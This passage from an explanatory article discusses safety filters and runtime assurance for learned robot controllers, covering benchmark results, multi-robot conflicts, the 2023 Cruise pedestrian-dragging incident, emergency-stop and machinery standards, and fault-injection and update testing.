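| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it without breaking a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 78% | 58% |
| Diffusion Policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% |
| ACT | 74% | 62% |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% |

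Both policies completed fewer tasks with the filter. Strict priority makes much of this loss unavoidable, because the unfiltered policies often succeeded by pushing obstacles aside. The second column is a better measure of unnecessary losses, since it includes only tasks completed safely. Diffusion Policy gained 10 points there, so the filter often steered it towards a safe solution. ACT lost 4 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with this many runs.

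Across the 32 policy versions that Jung and colleagues tested, the filter changed the rate of safe success by between −18 and +16 points. Policies that committed to 16 movements at a time did worse on average than those that committed to 8. Safe completion also took longer with the filter. Diffusion Policy needed nearly twice as many steps, apparently because it kept proposing movements that the filter rejected.

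On a physical arm, the filter took 0.42 seconds per plan and assumed that obstacles stay still. The arm avoided stationary wine glasses, but a person walking at 1 metre per second moves 42 centimetres in that time. Thumm and colleagues' method allows for moving people by calculating everywhere they could be at each moment, including the effects of measurement error and delay, and comparing this with everywhere the robot could be until it has stopped.

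Thumm and colleagues found it hard to train a policy to need fewer overrides by penalising each one, because the penalty was difficult to tune. In one task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the failsafe took over. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to avoid triggering the failsafe above all else, and its performance collapsed. They instead check the policy's entire next action in advance and replace it if it would trigger the failsafe.

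### Several robots in one corridor

Overrides can also conflict with each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that giving each component its own Simplex controller doesn't secure the whole system, because the components interact. Suppose a person is walking towards the hospital robot and a second robot is close behind it. The hospital robot can reverse to avoid the person or stand still to avoid the other robot, but not both.

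*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with three simulated air taxis. Each pair starts in a state from which the two aircraft could avoid each other, but when all three try to avoid collisions, they still come closer than the required distance. Researchers call such a starting state a "leaky corner". Finding these states exactly requires analysing all the vehicles together, which quickly takes too much computation as their number grows.

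Their method tries to keep vehicles out of such states. They calculate a distance beyond which a vehicle can stay safe whatever its neighbour does. If at most one neighbour is closer than that, the vehicle can cooperate with that neighbour while the others keep away. Training penalises the policy when two or more neighbours are within this distance and approaching. If a conflict arises anyway, the safety filter responds to the neighbour that needs the most urgent correction.

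With eight simulated drones, the method produced no near-collisions, while two earlier methods produced them in about 9% of the recorded data. In a hardware test, three drones finished a shared route in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds for a policy trained without the safety filter. The results for air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air, were less clear. Where several routes merged, near-collisions made up 0.021% of the data, compared with 0.055% for a policy trained without any safety measures. Where two routes crossed, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs. The physical drones got their positions from an external tracking system, not their own sensors.

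A filter that responds to the most urgent neighbour may not follow a ranking. If the hospital ranks people above other robots, the filter might react to a robot 0.2 metres away by reversing into the path of a person 0.6 metres away. To preserve the ranking, it would have to use urgency only to choose among commands that don't endanger people.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

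Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. According to its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the collision detection system had classified the impact as a side collision, and the software responded to side collisions by pulling over out of traffic. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A side camera had the woman's legs in view from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

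The Cruise car's detection clearly failed, since it got both the type of collision and the woman's location wrong. Nothing in the published findings indicates that Cruise had ranked clearing the road above protecting a person. A correct ranking would not have helped, because the software detected no conflict between the two. The movement was not a priority violation if judged only by what the software had recognised, but in hindsight it was, because the car could have protected the woman from further injury by staying still.

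Cruise's software also chose the wrong "safe" action. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side, and staying put can be dangerous on a level crossing or a fast road. The software chose between the two based on a single classification, even though the wrong choice could kill someone. A more cautious design would have let the car move only with positive evidence that nobody was under or near it. The recall changed the software so that the car would stay put after a collision like this one.

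The backup in a Simplex design therefore needs a ranking too. A proof that the backup brings the car safely to the roadside would not have ruled out this accident if its model contained no person under the car. Ordinary driving was also unlikely to reveal the fault, since Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A tester could instead place a dummy under a stationary car and check whether the car tries to move.

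### What standards and law require

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. It must not impair functions that protect people in other ways, such as releasing someone who is trapped. The machine may cut power at once or brake under control first and then cut power. Resetting the stop button must not restart the machine. On the hospital robot, the button therefore outranks the learned policy and its automatic backup, and it needs a path to the motors that neither can block.

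ISO 13849 grades the reliability of the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, from level *a* to level *e*. At level *d*, for example, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours. The designer must validate each safety function by analysis and, where that isn't enough, by testing, which includes checking how the function behaves when a component fails. The failure rate covers hardware faults but not how often a working neural network overlooks a person, so a robot could meet level *d* with a detector that often misses people.

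ISO 10218, which received a major revision in 2025, applies these ideas to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, where the integrator must verify and validate the safety functions. Manufacturers must also supply stopping times and distances, which the integrator needs for calculations like the one that gave 0.6 metres. The makers of a hospital delivery robot would need other standards for the machine as a whole, because it is not an industrial robot, but they could measure its stopping distance in the same way.

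The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which would rule out braking that tips the load onto someone. It also requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in.

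The wording is ambiguous about a network that learned from data but whose weights no longer change after it leaves the factory. A Simplex design may make the question easier, because if a conventional monitor, detector and backup perform the safety function, the manufacturer can argue that the learned policy isn't a safety component. That argument is much weaker if the monitor depends on a neural network to detect people.

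### Breaking the robot on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and check whether the robot still responds correctly. Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering, which tests whether the backup can rescue the robot from a bad main controller, but not what happens when the monitor or its sensors fail. For the hospital robot, the tests should also include a camera that keeps sending its last image of an empty corridor, a second program that sends speed commands to the motors, and a wet floor that weakens the brakes.

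Engineers can easily inject a delay and check its effect against a precise prediction. With a dummy 0.8 metres ahead, the robot should stop with 0.2 metres to spare. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.15 metres to the stopping distance, so the robot should still stop in time, but an extra 0.15 seconds adds 0.225 metres, so it should hit the dummy. If it doesn't, the injected delay may not have taken effect, or the engineers' figures for delay and braking may be wrong.

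The right response to a detected fault depends on whether someone else can take control. Auto GCAS deactivates itself if a supporting system fails, because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. A hospital robot has nobody to take over, so if its person detector fails, it should stop rather than switch the detector off and keep driving. The monitor can detect many such faults by checking that each component sends a regular signal and that its readings are plausible. A frozen camera image may pass both checks unless the monitor also compares timestamps.

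Software updates reopen some of these questions. Hobbs and colleagues count it as an advantage of runtime assurance that engineers needn't repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. This follows from the induction argument, but only if the update leaves everything else alone. A larger network on the same processor could slow the monitor down, and a new camera driver could delay the images that it relies on. The hospital therefore needs to know what an update changed before deciding what to repeat:

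| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights for the learned policy | Conflict trials, task performance, frequency of overrides, and the monitor's timing if they share a processor |
| New person detector | Tests for missed people and false alarms, response delay, injected camera faults |
| New motor firmware | Tests of every path to the motors, response delay, emergency stop |
| Heavier load or different tyres | Braking distance, tipping, the switching distance and the proof of the backup |
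| New priority order | All conflict trials, and the choice of backup action |

The first row matters even if the safety proof still holds. RAIL's filter helped some policies and hindered others, so a new policy with the same filter may abandon deliveries that the old one completed safely.

An update can also have legal consequences under the Machinery Regulation. A change made after a machine's sale counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs significant new protective measures. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. This could happen to a hospital that retrained its robot's person detector on its own recordings.
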